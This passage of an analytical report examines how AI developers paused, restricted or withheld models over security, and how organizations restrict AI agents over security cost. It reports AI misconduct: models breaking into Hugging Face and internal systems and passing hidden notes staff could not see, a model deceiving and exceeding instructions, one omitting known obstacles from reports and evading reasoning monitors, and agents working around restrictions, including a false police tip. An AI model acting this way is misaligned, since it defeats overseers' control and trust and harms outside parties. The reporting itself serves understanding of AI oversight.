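In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described the safeguards it would require. A company that has to write the standard while a valuable model is on hold is under pressure to choose a standard it can meet soon.

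OpenAI has since moved toward requiring evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases aspirational for now and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

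OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, so it has to pay for monitoring as well as isolation.

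### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic justified version 3 by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

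Whether the argument works depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds an expected 0.01 catastrophic incidents a year, and two careless ones add 0.04 each, for a total of 0.09. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.08. But its customers and investors may move to the careless developers, which then grow faster. If this growth raises the expected incidents from each to 0.046 a year, the total becomes 0.092, slightly more than before the pause. The pause lowers the total if each careless developer's figure rises by less than 0.005, which is an eighth of its original 0.04.

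Nobody has measured that response, and the figures could be very different. A pause might also have the opposite effect on rivals, by showing regulators that the danger is serious or by making customers ask what other developers are doing. Safety research that only a leading developer can do would have to offset the risk from that developer's own models.

The argument is weaker for model theft than for some other dangers, because a thief wants the best model available. If the careful developer has the most capable model, its poor security adds a risk that no rival's model already creates. Anthropic's commitment about being in the lead reflects this, but it ends when the lead does, and a model only slightly ahead could still be the most attractive one to steal.

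Another problem with the argument is that every developer can regard itself as the careful one and its rivals as the reason it cannot stop. If they all do, each continues with safeguards it considers inadequate and can point to the others as proof that stopping would be useless.

OpenAI now makes a similar case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government measures that change developers' incentives and help them monitor one another. *AI-today.org*, a site that publishes AI-assisted summaries, reported on 1 December that OpenAI had proposed shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI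 argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, and described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. It did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

A rule requiring every developer to adopt an expensive safeguard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of paying for it. UN Regulation 155 did this for carmakers in the EU. Someone has to enforce such a rule, and Anthropic thinks third parties that oversee all the relevant developers would probably do this best.

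### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized Anthropic for abandoning a promise in its earlier policy that others had relied on. GovAI notes that safety frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. An official who believed that Anthropic would stop voluntarily may have seen less need for a law that could force it to. People may also have joined Anthropic partly because of the promise, and they cannot take back the work they have done.

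GovAI views the change more favorably. It considers honesty about a company's constraints better than commitments the company would not keep. If Anthropic was going to carry on anyway when competitors did, the old promise gave false comfort, and governments are better off knowing they cannot depend on it.

The two views disagree less than they seem to, because a company can be right to admit that it will not keep a promise and still have wronged the people who trusted it. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have broken the promise. By its own account, the situation that worried it had not occurred, so the promise was never tested against a safeguard that was too expensive or too slow to build. Anthropic's decision to withdraw the promise is evidence that it expected the consequences of keeping it to be unacceptable.

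A promise to pause is most useful when a developer would lose a lot by pausing, because it needs no promise to make it pause when it would lose little. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest on the point that matters most for security spending, which is that Anthropic gave up the unconditional part of its commitment. That part would have bound Anthropic when it could not afford adequate security and its rivals were not waiting. GovAI's defense is strongest if the alternative was to keep the wording and quietly weaken the standard, which the developer of any such framework can do.

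### Who can stop a release?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. Both must approve each Risk Report, so either can presumably block it. The officer must also make sure the company puts enough resources into the policy.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its competitors already create. This is the strongest check in the policy because it applies when the company has most reason to excuse itself. But they approve a report that appears every few months, not each release. The board also approves changes to the policy after consulting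 the trust, so the trust cannot veto a weaker version.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person accepts any residual risk and also decides how much to spend on safeguards, so they can underfund security and then accept the resulting risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the framework allows the board to reverse them where necessary. In the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks that the code of practice covers.

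The quality of these decisions depends on the staff who assess the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains.

The 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft likewise leave the decision to internal bodies or executives, and none gives an outsider a veto.

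Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine its reasoning. It must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Reviewers can fault the company for spending too little on security but have no power to stop it from going ahead.

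## When have AI developers held back a model or feature on security grounds?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all delayed, restricted or dropped a model or feature since 2024 because it was not secure enough or a model misbehaved. None of them has said it gave one up permanently because securing it cost too much. Most of the delays ended within weeks or months, once the developer had paid for safeguards or limited who could use the product.

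### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had reduced some of their safeguards to test their full capabilities. According to OpenAI, the models also broke into parts of its own research systems, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services and that, for months beforehand, they had left one another notes on a message board that staff did not know existed.

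OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it hardened its research systems, tested them with its own attacks and extended its monitoring.

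Astra then gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model weights. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the new safeguards.

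| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Research use of its most advanced models with code or internet tools | Some workloads resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Resumed on a smaller scale after two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra and hacking research below the new security standard | A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August |
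| Smaller experimental training runs | Some were still on hold on 1 September |
| The public release of Astra | Went ahead in early September, with limits on its hacking abilities |

By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how the company had resumed its most advanced training with stronger defenses.

OpenAI gave no figure for the "great cost and delays" of meeting its new standards. The closest estimate comes from experts who told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. This excludes the new safeguards and the delays.

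OpenAI also lost time to its competitors by pausing. Days before the 18 August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI paused anyway, so competition does not rule out a developer stopping alone for a few weeks. It is much harder to know whether any developer would stop alone for a year, and this episode provides little evidence either way.

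OpenAI's posts attribute these decisions to the company without naming who made them, though its framework leaves such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

### How Astra reached the public

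OpenAI delayed its Astra model but always expected to sell it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company would eventually release the model, and suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. But when OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, it also judged that Astra's safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. It supported that judgment with two comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

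- Testers used known tricks for getting a model to help with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

In the first result, the model itself still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on separate software to detect misuse. The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and a model that passes it may still fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

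Astra was on general release by 3 September, four weeks after the first warning (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its access program for cybersecurity defenders.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards could slow, pause or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. If the hospital's vendor had built its email agent on Astra, a false alarm could leave a patient's record half updated.

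### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. It gave access to a group of large technology companies, a bank and several dozen organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to this program, called Project Glasswing.

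The danger in this case came mainly from customers. A model that finds a security flaw for the engineer who will repair it can find the same flaw for an attacker, and no safeguard can reliably distinguish them by what they type. Limiting access to selected customers is a cruder method, but it works with existing technology. The developer loses the revenue from everyone it turns away.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make the Preview generally available, which makes this one of the closest cases to a lasting refusal. But it also said it wanted to release models of similar ability widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It has since released other powerful models, including Claude Fable 5.

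In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with each customer approved individually, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Individual approval is slow and needs staff, so it is practical for fifty companies but not for millions of subscribers. By September, Fortune (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's current frontier model.

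### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The problem was the model's own behavior. It showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This fault seems to have been closely tied to what made the model valuable. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Jain said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior,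 according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Persistence makes an agent more useful when it meets a broken web form, but also more dangerous, because the agent may try to get around a permission that somebody withheld on purpose.

In news reports, Beaumont called this a delay, while Ray and Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

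GPT-6.2 Astra was not obviously much better behaved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes highlights of the safety report, according to which the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new model.

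Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the version OpenAI dropped, so they cannot show how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed. They do suggest that OpenAI does not require steady improvement. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. If he is right, OpenAI is relying more on monitoring as its models get better at evading it.

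### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

Anthropic has also held back part of its own testing. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

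Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protected outsiders, such as police officers who might otherwise have to investigate a murder tip that a model made up. It probably also made testing less realistic. Engineers can build copies of websites for an agent to practice on, but copies cost money and will miss some of the oddities of the real internet. A developer that tests only on copies may therefore learn about a dangerous behavior after release, when customers connect the model to the real internet.

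The suspension applied to evaluations and did not withdraw any product. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the following month.

### Microsoft Recall and OpenAI's open model

Microsoft's redesign of Recall was the most thorough one made on security grounds, and it began before the other cases described here. Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make the screenshots searchable, so that a user can find a half-remembered web page or message. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to launch it on 18 June on a new line of PCs.

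Security researchers found that early versions of Recall stored the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Any malicious program running under the user's account could copy this database, which held a record of nearly everything the person had read or typed. One researcher published a tool that did this automatically.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that it would encrypt the database and require a face, fingerprint or PIN to open it. Six days later, it withdrew the feature from the launch. In September, it described a new design that processed the screenshots in a protected part of the computer's memory, was meant to filter out passwords and card numbers, and let users remove Recall completely. After another delay, volunteer testers got it in November. General release began on 25 April 2025, just over ten months late.

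Microsoft has not published what the redesign cost. The PCs went on sale without one of their most advertised features, and the publicity was terrible. But Recall was a new feature for a line of computers that Microsoft hoped to sell for years, so the company had far longer to recover the expense than Volkswagen had with the last Transporters.

Some of the remaining risk falls on people who never chose the feature. If one person in a conversation turns Recall on, it can store what the others write. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots of its Windows app by default, so another developer took on part of the work of protecting users.

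OpenAI's delay in the summer of 2025 was much shorter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, to allow more safety tests, while rivals such as Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to AINews. OpenAI published the weights less than a month later. After releasing open weights, a company can't add a safeguard or withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers, so a few weeks of testing beforehand are worth more.

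### Was cost ever the reason?

The table sorts the cases by the main reason the developer gave, or that best fits what it did.

| Case | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Not secure in time | Released after a redesign |
| OpenAI's open model, 2025 | Safety tests unfinished | Released within a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Misuse by customers | Limited to selected organizations |
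| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A government request over security | OpenAI's leading model by September |
| OpenAI's research workloads, 2026 | Not secure in time | Many resumed, including the largest run |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not secure in time, and misuse by customers | Released with limits on hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Misaligned behavior | Dropped, and a successor released |
| Anthropic's live internet tests, 2026 | Misaligned behavior | Suspended |

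No developer described its system as too costly to secure. The closest cases to lasting refusals are GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, and the Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to sell to the public.

This is partly because a leading model can earn enough to justify even large security bills. In an invented example, a developer expects a model to earn $40 million a week for 26 weeks, until a better one replaces it. Safeguards would cost $150 million and delay the release by four weeks. The developer would lose $160 million in sales during the delay but earn $880 million over the remaining 22 weeks, or $730 million after paying for the safeguards. If it refused to release the model, it would forgo that $730 million. The developer can also reuse many of the safeguards on its next model, so it need not recover their whole cost from this one.

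The answer changes if the model will soon be replaced. If its replacement were seven weeks away, the same delay would leave only three weeks of sales, worth $120 million, which would not cover the $150 million of safeguards. The developer would do better to drop the model and put the work into its successor, much as Volkswagen did with the Transporter. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been in roughly this position, because OpenAI was releasing new versions every month or two and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI has not said that it made this calculation, and the reason it gave, the model's behavior, is enough to explain the decision.

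Cost may also have contributed to the delays described as a matter of time. OpenAI could presumably have shortened some of them with more engineers. It had to choose which work to move to secure systems first, and it gave priority to safety and alignment research. Moving a lower-priority experiment could easily have cost more than its results were worth, in which case a sensible manager would have abandoned it. The company would then have given up the work because of the cost of security, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

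Developers' stated reasons also deserve some caution. A developer may win credit for responsibility by saying it is holding back a model to protect the public, whereas admitting that it cannot afford adequate security may frighten customers and, in the months before a share sale, investors. A restricted release can also suit a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone. Outsiders can check whether a model was released to the public, but they have no comparable way to check how much the cost of securing it affected the decision.

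## Do organizations that use AI refuse deployments because of the cost of security?

Organizations often restrict AI systems because of security concerns, but they rarely say publicly that they rejected one because securing it cost too much. When security is expensive, they seem more likely to do less of it or to give the system less authority. Official guidance describes which uses are dangerous but not what it costs to make them safe.

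### What the official advice rules out

David C writes that some systems "may not be a good use case for LLMs" and leaves each organization to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. He does not seem to expect many to refuse deployments. By about 2010, many websites relied on SQL databases, but few had protection against SQL injection, and practices improved only after a decade of breaches. He warns that the same could happen as developers build generative AI into most applications.

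The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 is more specific. Besides limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, it advises organizations not to let an agent:

- read more than its task requires, as a calendar assistant does if it can see everyone's meetings instead of one user's
- change its own privileges
- write to the logs that record what it did
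- reset systems, send data out of the network or delete critical records before a person has approved the action.

One scenario in the guidance shows why an agent's permissions matter as much as its task. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, but reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken every action.

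The agencies say in their introduction that organizations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they advise starting with such tasks and continuing to assess the agent. The conclusion's advice leaves room to expand and fits the rest of the document better, since an organization that kept to trivial tasks would hardly need rules about deleting critical records. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, left the low-risk limit out of the main recommendations in its announcement of the guidance. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, also describes low-risk tasks as a starting point. A hospital could therefore cite the same document to justify either refusing the email agent or running a cautious pilot.

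### Does the guidance contain a test for refusal?

The guidance sets no level of residual risk at which an organization must refuse a deployment, and it does not tell organizations to compare the cost of safeguards with the value of the agent. When the agencies write about cost, they mean the cost of an error, which they give as a reason for human review. They come closest to a cost-benefit test when they tell operators to manage security diligently "lest the agents cause more harm than good", but that comparison leaves out the cost of security.

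The conclusion calls governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". This implies that a hospital that cannot afford monitoring should not deploy the agent, however much the agent would save.

But the agencies don't say how much monitoring is enough. Their recommendations range from naming who is responsible for an agent to running several independent monitoring systems that check one another. A rural hospital could easily name someone responsible but probably couldn't afford several monitoring systems. The agencies don't rank their dozens of recommendations by cost or by how much risk each one removes, so the hospital would have to guess which ones it could skip.

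The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was blunter in its own post about the guidance, which New Business reprinted. It said that if an organization cannot "understand, monitor or contain" an agent's actions, the agent is "not ready for deployment". This is the clearest official ground for refusing a deployment, although "not ready" suggests a delay rather than a refusal.

The hospital could restrict the email agent's permissions to contain it and pay someone to monitor it. Understanding the agent is harder. The joint guidance describes agents' decisions as opaque and notes that identical prompts may lead to different actions. Read strictly, the NCSC's rule would therefore exclude practically every current agent. If staff need only know what the agent is for and what it can access, the rule would exclude few projects other than careless ones.

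The NCSC also tells organizations to decide before launch who can stop an agent, and to give that person the power and the incentive to do it. This is good advice for any deployment that might need to be withdrawn, because a manager with the power to stop it has no incentive to do so if their bonus depends on the launch.

Two agencies issued further advice in August 2026. One of them, the Australian Signals Directorate, described an agent that completed its user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user, who may well have thought the task harmless, had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. An organization that judges "low risk" only by what could happen to itself would miss this kind of harm to others.

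The NCSC's interim advice followed on 20 August. It tells organizations to work out how much autonomy a task needs and to keep reassessing whether that autonomy is proportionate to their risk tolerance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Cyber roundup*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says the advice takes risk appetite into account when determining controls. This works only if an organization knows its risk appetite, and the 2026 survey of directors suggests that many organizations have never written theirs down.

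### How many organizations have stopped an AI system?

In Aikido Security's *State of AI in Pentesting*, 76% of respondents said that worries about security or safety had led their organization to "stop, restrict, or roll back AI-driven behavior" in the past 12 months. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security*, which reports this figure, gives the impression that refusals are common. But the question was broad enough that a respondent could say yes because their company had abandoned a large project or because a team had once blocked a coding assistant from changing a file.

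The research firm Sapio surveyed 200 security leaders and 200 senior engineering leaders for the report, all at companies that build their software for the cloud. Of the 400 respondents, 140 were in the United States and the rest were in Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The share answering yes rose from 49% among teams that release software monthly or less often to 98% among those that release several times a day. Teams that release more often probably use more AI and have more chances to intervene, so many of the yes answers may describe routine corrections.

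Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* asked what prevents organizations from expanding their use of agents. Security or compliance was the most common answer, at 40%, followed by cost or limited resources, at 35%. Docker describes security as the "#1 challenge" for the 40%, but respondents could evidently choose several barriers, since the five listed add up to 171%. Security and cost were separate answers, so the results don't show how many respondents had the cost of security in mind. Between 0% and 35% could have chosen both.

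Docker surveyed 805 people who make or influence software purchasing decisions and who said they could explain agentic AI to a colleague. Docker acknowledges that this group is ahead of the wider market and that it cannot calculate a margin of error. Despite their worries, 60% of respondents said their organization already had agents in production. In financial services, 52% called the security of agent tools a major challenge, and 58% had at least one agent in production.

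Security staff report more delay than refusal. A survey for Apono, which sells access-control software, covered 250 senior security professionals at organizations with at least 250 employees. Of these, 77% said security and data concerns had caused moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny of agent projects, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, IT Brief UK). Some of the projects with reduced scope may have lost the feature that made them worthwhile, but these categories do not show how many projects were canceled.

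Security, privacy or compliance was the top barrier to AI agents, at 52%, in a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Yet 74% of respondents expected their AI budgets to rise again the following year, according to SecurityBrief US.

All four sponsors sell products that an organization worried about AI security might buy. For example, Aikido Security sells security testing, and Docker sells software that isolates programs from one another. The sponsors benefit from publicizing that these worries are widespread. They have less reason to ask about refusals, because an organization that declines an agent doesn't need to protect it.

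ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, is more independent, although it sells training. Its 2026 poll found that AI adoption is accelerating faster than organizations' readiness to secure it. *The AI Security Gap*, ISACA's report on the poll, says organizations need not step back from AI, but advises them to improve their controls. That is sensible advice for organizations that can afford the controls, but the report doesn't say what the others should do.

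### Cutting the testing instead of the project

Aikido Security's survey provides more direct evidence about cost through its questions on penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The questions concern software in general, not only AI. The average test cost about €25,000 and took 2.6 weeks. At that rate, a company that released a new version every week and tested each one would spend about €1.3 million a year and receive each report after the next version was in use.

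Of the companies in the report, 76% release significant changes at least weekly, but only 21% check security at every release. After repairing a flaw, 42% delay the retest because of cost or scheduling. The report gives two different figures, 51% and 64%, for the share of companies where testing either delays releases or leads teams to release software with known risks. These companies will not pay for security beyond a certain level, and many release their software without it.

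The hospital could easily end up in the same position. If its vendor changed the model every month and each test cost €25,000, testing would cost €300,000 a year, about as much as the email agent saves in the earlier examples. The hospital might test the agent once, approve it, and keep using it through the next eleven changes without testing it again. It would have decided that adequate testing was unaffordable without considering whether to withdraw the agent.

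The same budget has to cover other security work. ITPro also reported a survey by the security company CybaVerse. In it, 86% of security professionals expected advanced AI to help hackers find flaws faster, creating more repair work, and more than two-thirds said their employer lacked the budget for that work. A hospital cannot avoid this cost by declining the email agent, because attackers will use AI whether or not the hospital does. But paying for the extra repairs leaves less money to secure the agent, which makes declining it more likely to be the right choice.

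### When the cost of security looks like a poor result

Organizations do drop AI projects, and the cost of security is probably part of the reason more often than they say. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributed failed pilots to "a combination of unclear business value, escalating cost, and inadequate risk controls". According to the article, a small trial can rely on manual oversight, but a full deployment needs stricter security rules, integration with other systems and compliance checks. Those costs come just as managers start asking for proof of savings.

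Suppose a hospital's pilot with five clerks goes well because a supervisor, whose time isn't charged to the project, reads everything the AI agent writes. The full version would save $300,000 a year, but licenses and integration would cost $150,000 and safeguards another $200,000. The project would lose $50,000, and the hospital's managers would probably record that it "did not deliver a return". Without the safeguards, it would have made $150,000, before counting losses from attacks. The project would appear in a survey as a commercial failure, even though the cost of security made it unprofitable.

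Other projects fail regardless of what security costs. Verma said that general-purpose assistants, such as those that summarize meetings, were not producing a tangible financial return. If an assistant saves each employee ten minutes a day but the employer cannot turn that time into lower costs or more output, cheaper safeguards will not make it profitable. She also saw interest in putting assistants and agents into production accelerating in 2026, so organizations were dropping individual projects while expanding their use of AI overall.

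### Named refusals and the reasons given for them

Early bans were mostly about confidentiality. In May 2023, Samsung barred employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after staff uploaded sensitive source code. In March 2024, the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft Copilot because the House's cybersecurity office thought the assistant could leak House data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, the House announced that staff would get a version of Copilot with stronger data protections.

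OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and connect to many services, prompted another round of bans in early 2026. Researchers found several weaknesses, including one that let attackers bypass its login. Meta and other large technology companies barred employees from using it for fear of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents.

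In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. It cited excessive energy use and security concerns, such as data leaks and unauthorized deletion of data. At the same time, several Chinese local governments were announcing measures to build an industry around the agent.

US banks have restricted both their customers' AI agents and their own. In October 2026, Abdullahi's *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026) reported that large banks were restricting agents that act for customers inside their accounts. In that case, the customer deploys the agent and the bank refuses it access to its systems. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cited banking and industry sources who said that some banks were also tightening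 controls on their own agents. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) described them as several mid-sized banks responding to incidents since June. These banks narrowed what their agents could do. Other companies responded to the fear of rogue agents in the same way, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

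| Decision | Reason given | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung bars ChatGPT and similar tools, 2023 | Staff had uploaded source code | Refusal over confidentiality |
| US House bars Copilot, 2024 | Data could reach unapproved cloud services | Refusal over confidentiality, later reversed |
| Meta bars OpenClaw, 2026 | Privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior | Refusal over confidentiality and security |
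| China restricts OpenClaw at state bodies and banks, 2026 | Data leaks, data deletion and energy use | Government restriction |
| Large US banks restrict customers' agents, 2026 | Security of customer accounts | Refusal of access |
| Some US banks tighten controls on their own agents, 2026 | Agents escaping their safeguards | Narrower scope |

None of these reasons is the cost of security. China's objection to energy use is about the cost of running the agent, not the cost of protecting it. A state-owned bank that stopped using OpenClaw because of the restriction did not need to decide whether the agent was worth securing.

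Cost could still be the reason for some of the other decisions. Meta has the money and the engineers to run OpenClaw on isolated computers with accounts that contain nothing sensitive. If it considered this, it presumably decided that the benefit was not worth the trouble. It may equally never have considered it, because it could ban OpenClaw with one email instead of spending weeks designing a safe version and estimating its price.

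An employer that skips that estimate can miss out on savings. Suppose an agent would save $5,000 a year for each employee who uses it, and a safe version would cost $300,000 a year plus $1,000 per user. A company with 40 interested employees would lose $140,000 a year on the safe version, so it should keep its ban. A company with 400 would gain $1.3 million a year and should lift its ban, but both companies might cite "security reasons" for barring the agent.

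The House's reversal suggests that some bans last only until somebody else pays for the protection. Microsoft could build a secure assistant and spread the cost over many government customers, so the House did not have to build its own. A vendor could do the same for a group of hospitals. An organization that bars a tool for confidentiality reasons should therefore check periodically whether a protected version has come onto the market.

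### What approval criteria measure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. At the hospital, a wrong address would go in a low tier because a clerk can correct it, while a deleted allergy warning would go in the top tier because it could lead to a fatal dose of penicillin. The hospital could then let the agent change addresses under light supervision and require a pharmacist to approve any change to an allergy record.

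These tiers help the hospital choose safeguards, but they don't show whether the agent is still worth having after the hospital pays for them. An allergy edit stays in the top tier whether the pharmacist's approval costs 50 cents or $5, and whether the agent saves $30,000 a year or $3 million. The federal rules for "high-impact" AI similarly sort systems by their effect on people's rights and safety.

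A list of prohibited uses is even simpler. If the hospital's list banned agents with access to patient records, staff could turn down the vendor in a minute. This helps small organizations, which might spend more on analyzing a proposal than the agent could save. But unless someone is responsible for reviewing the list, it will still exclude agents after the safeguards have become cheap.

Verma's advice comes closer to comparing costs with benefits. She recommends that organizations evaluate each use of AI on its impact and return, and notes that projects differ in investment, risk and complexity. ITPro concludes that the weakest candidates are costly to run, hard to govern and unclear in what they improve. These criteria make it easy to reject a project with all three faults, but they are less useful for a valuable agent that is expensive to secure, because they don't specify how high the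 security cost may be relative to the agent's value.

None of these criteria compares the price of adequate security with the benefit of the deployment. Many organizations probably make that comparison in their ordinary business case for a project. But the business case may include the security budget and omit the expected loss that remains after that money is spent. In the earlier example of a $10 million breach, this omission made a losing deployment look affordable.

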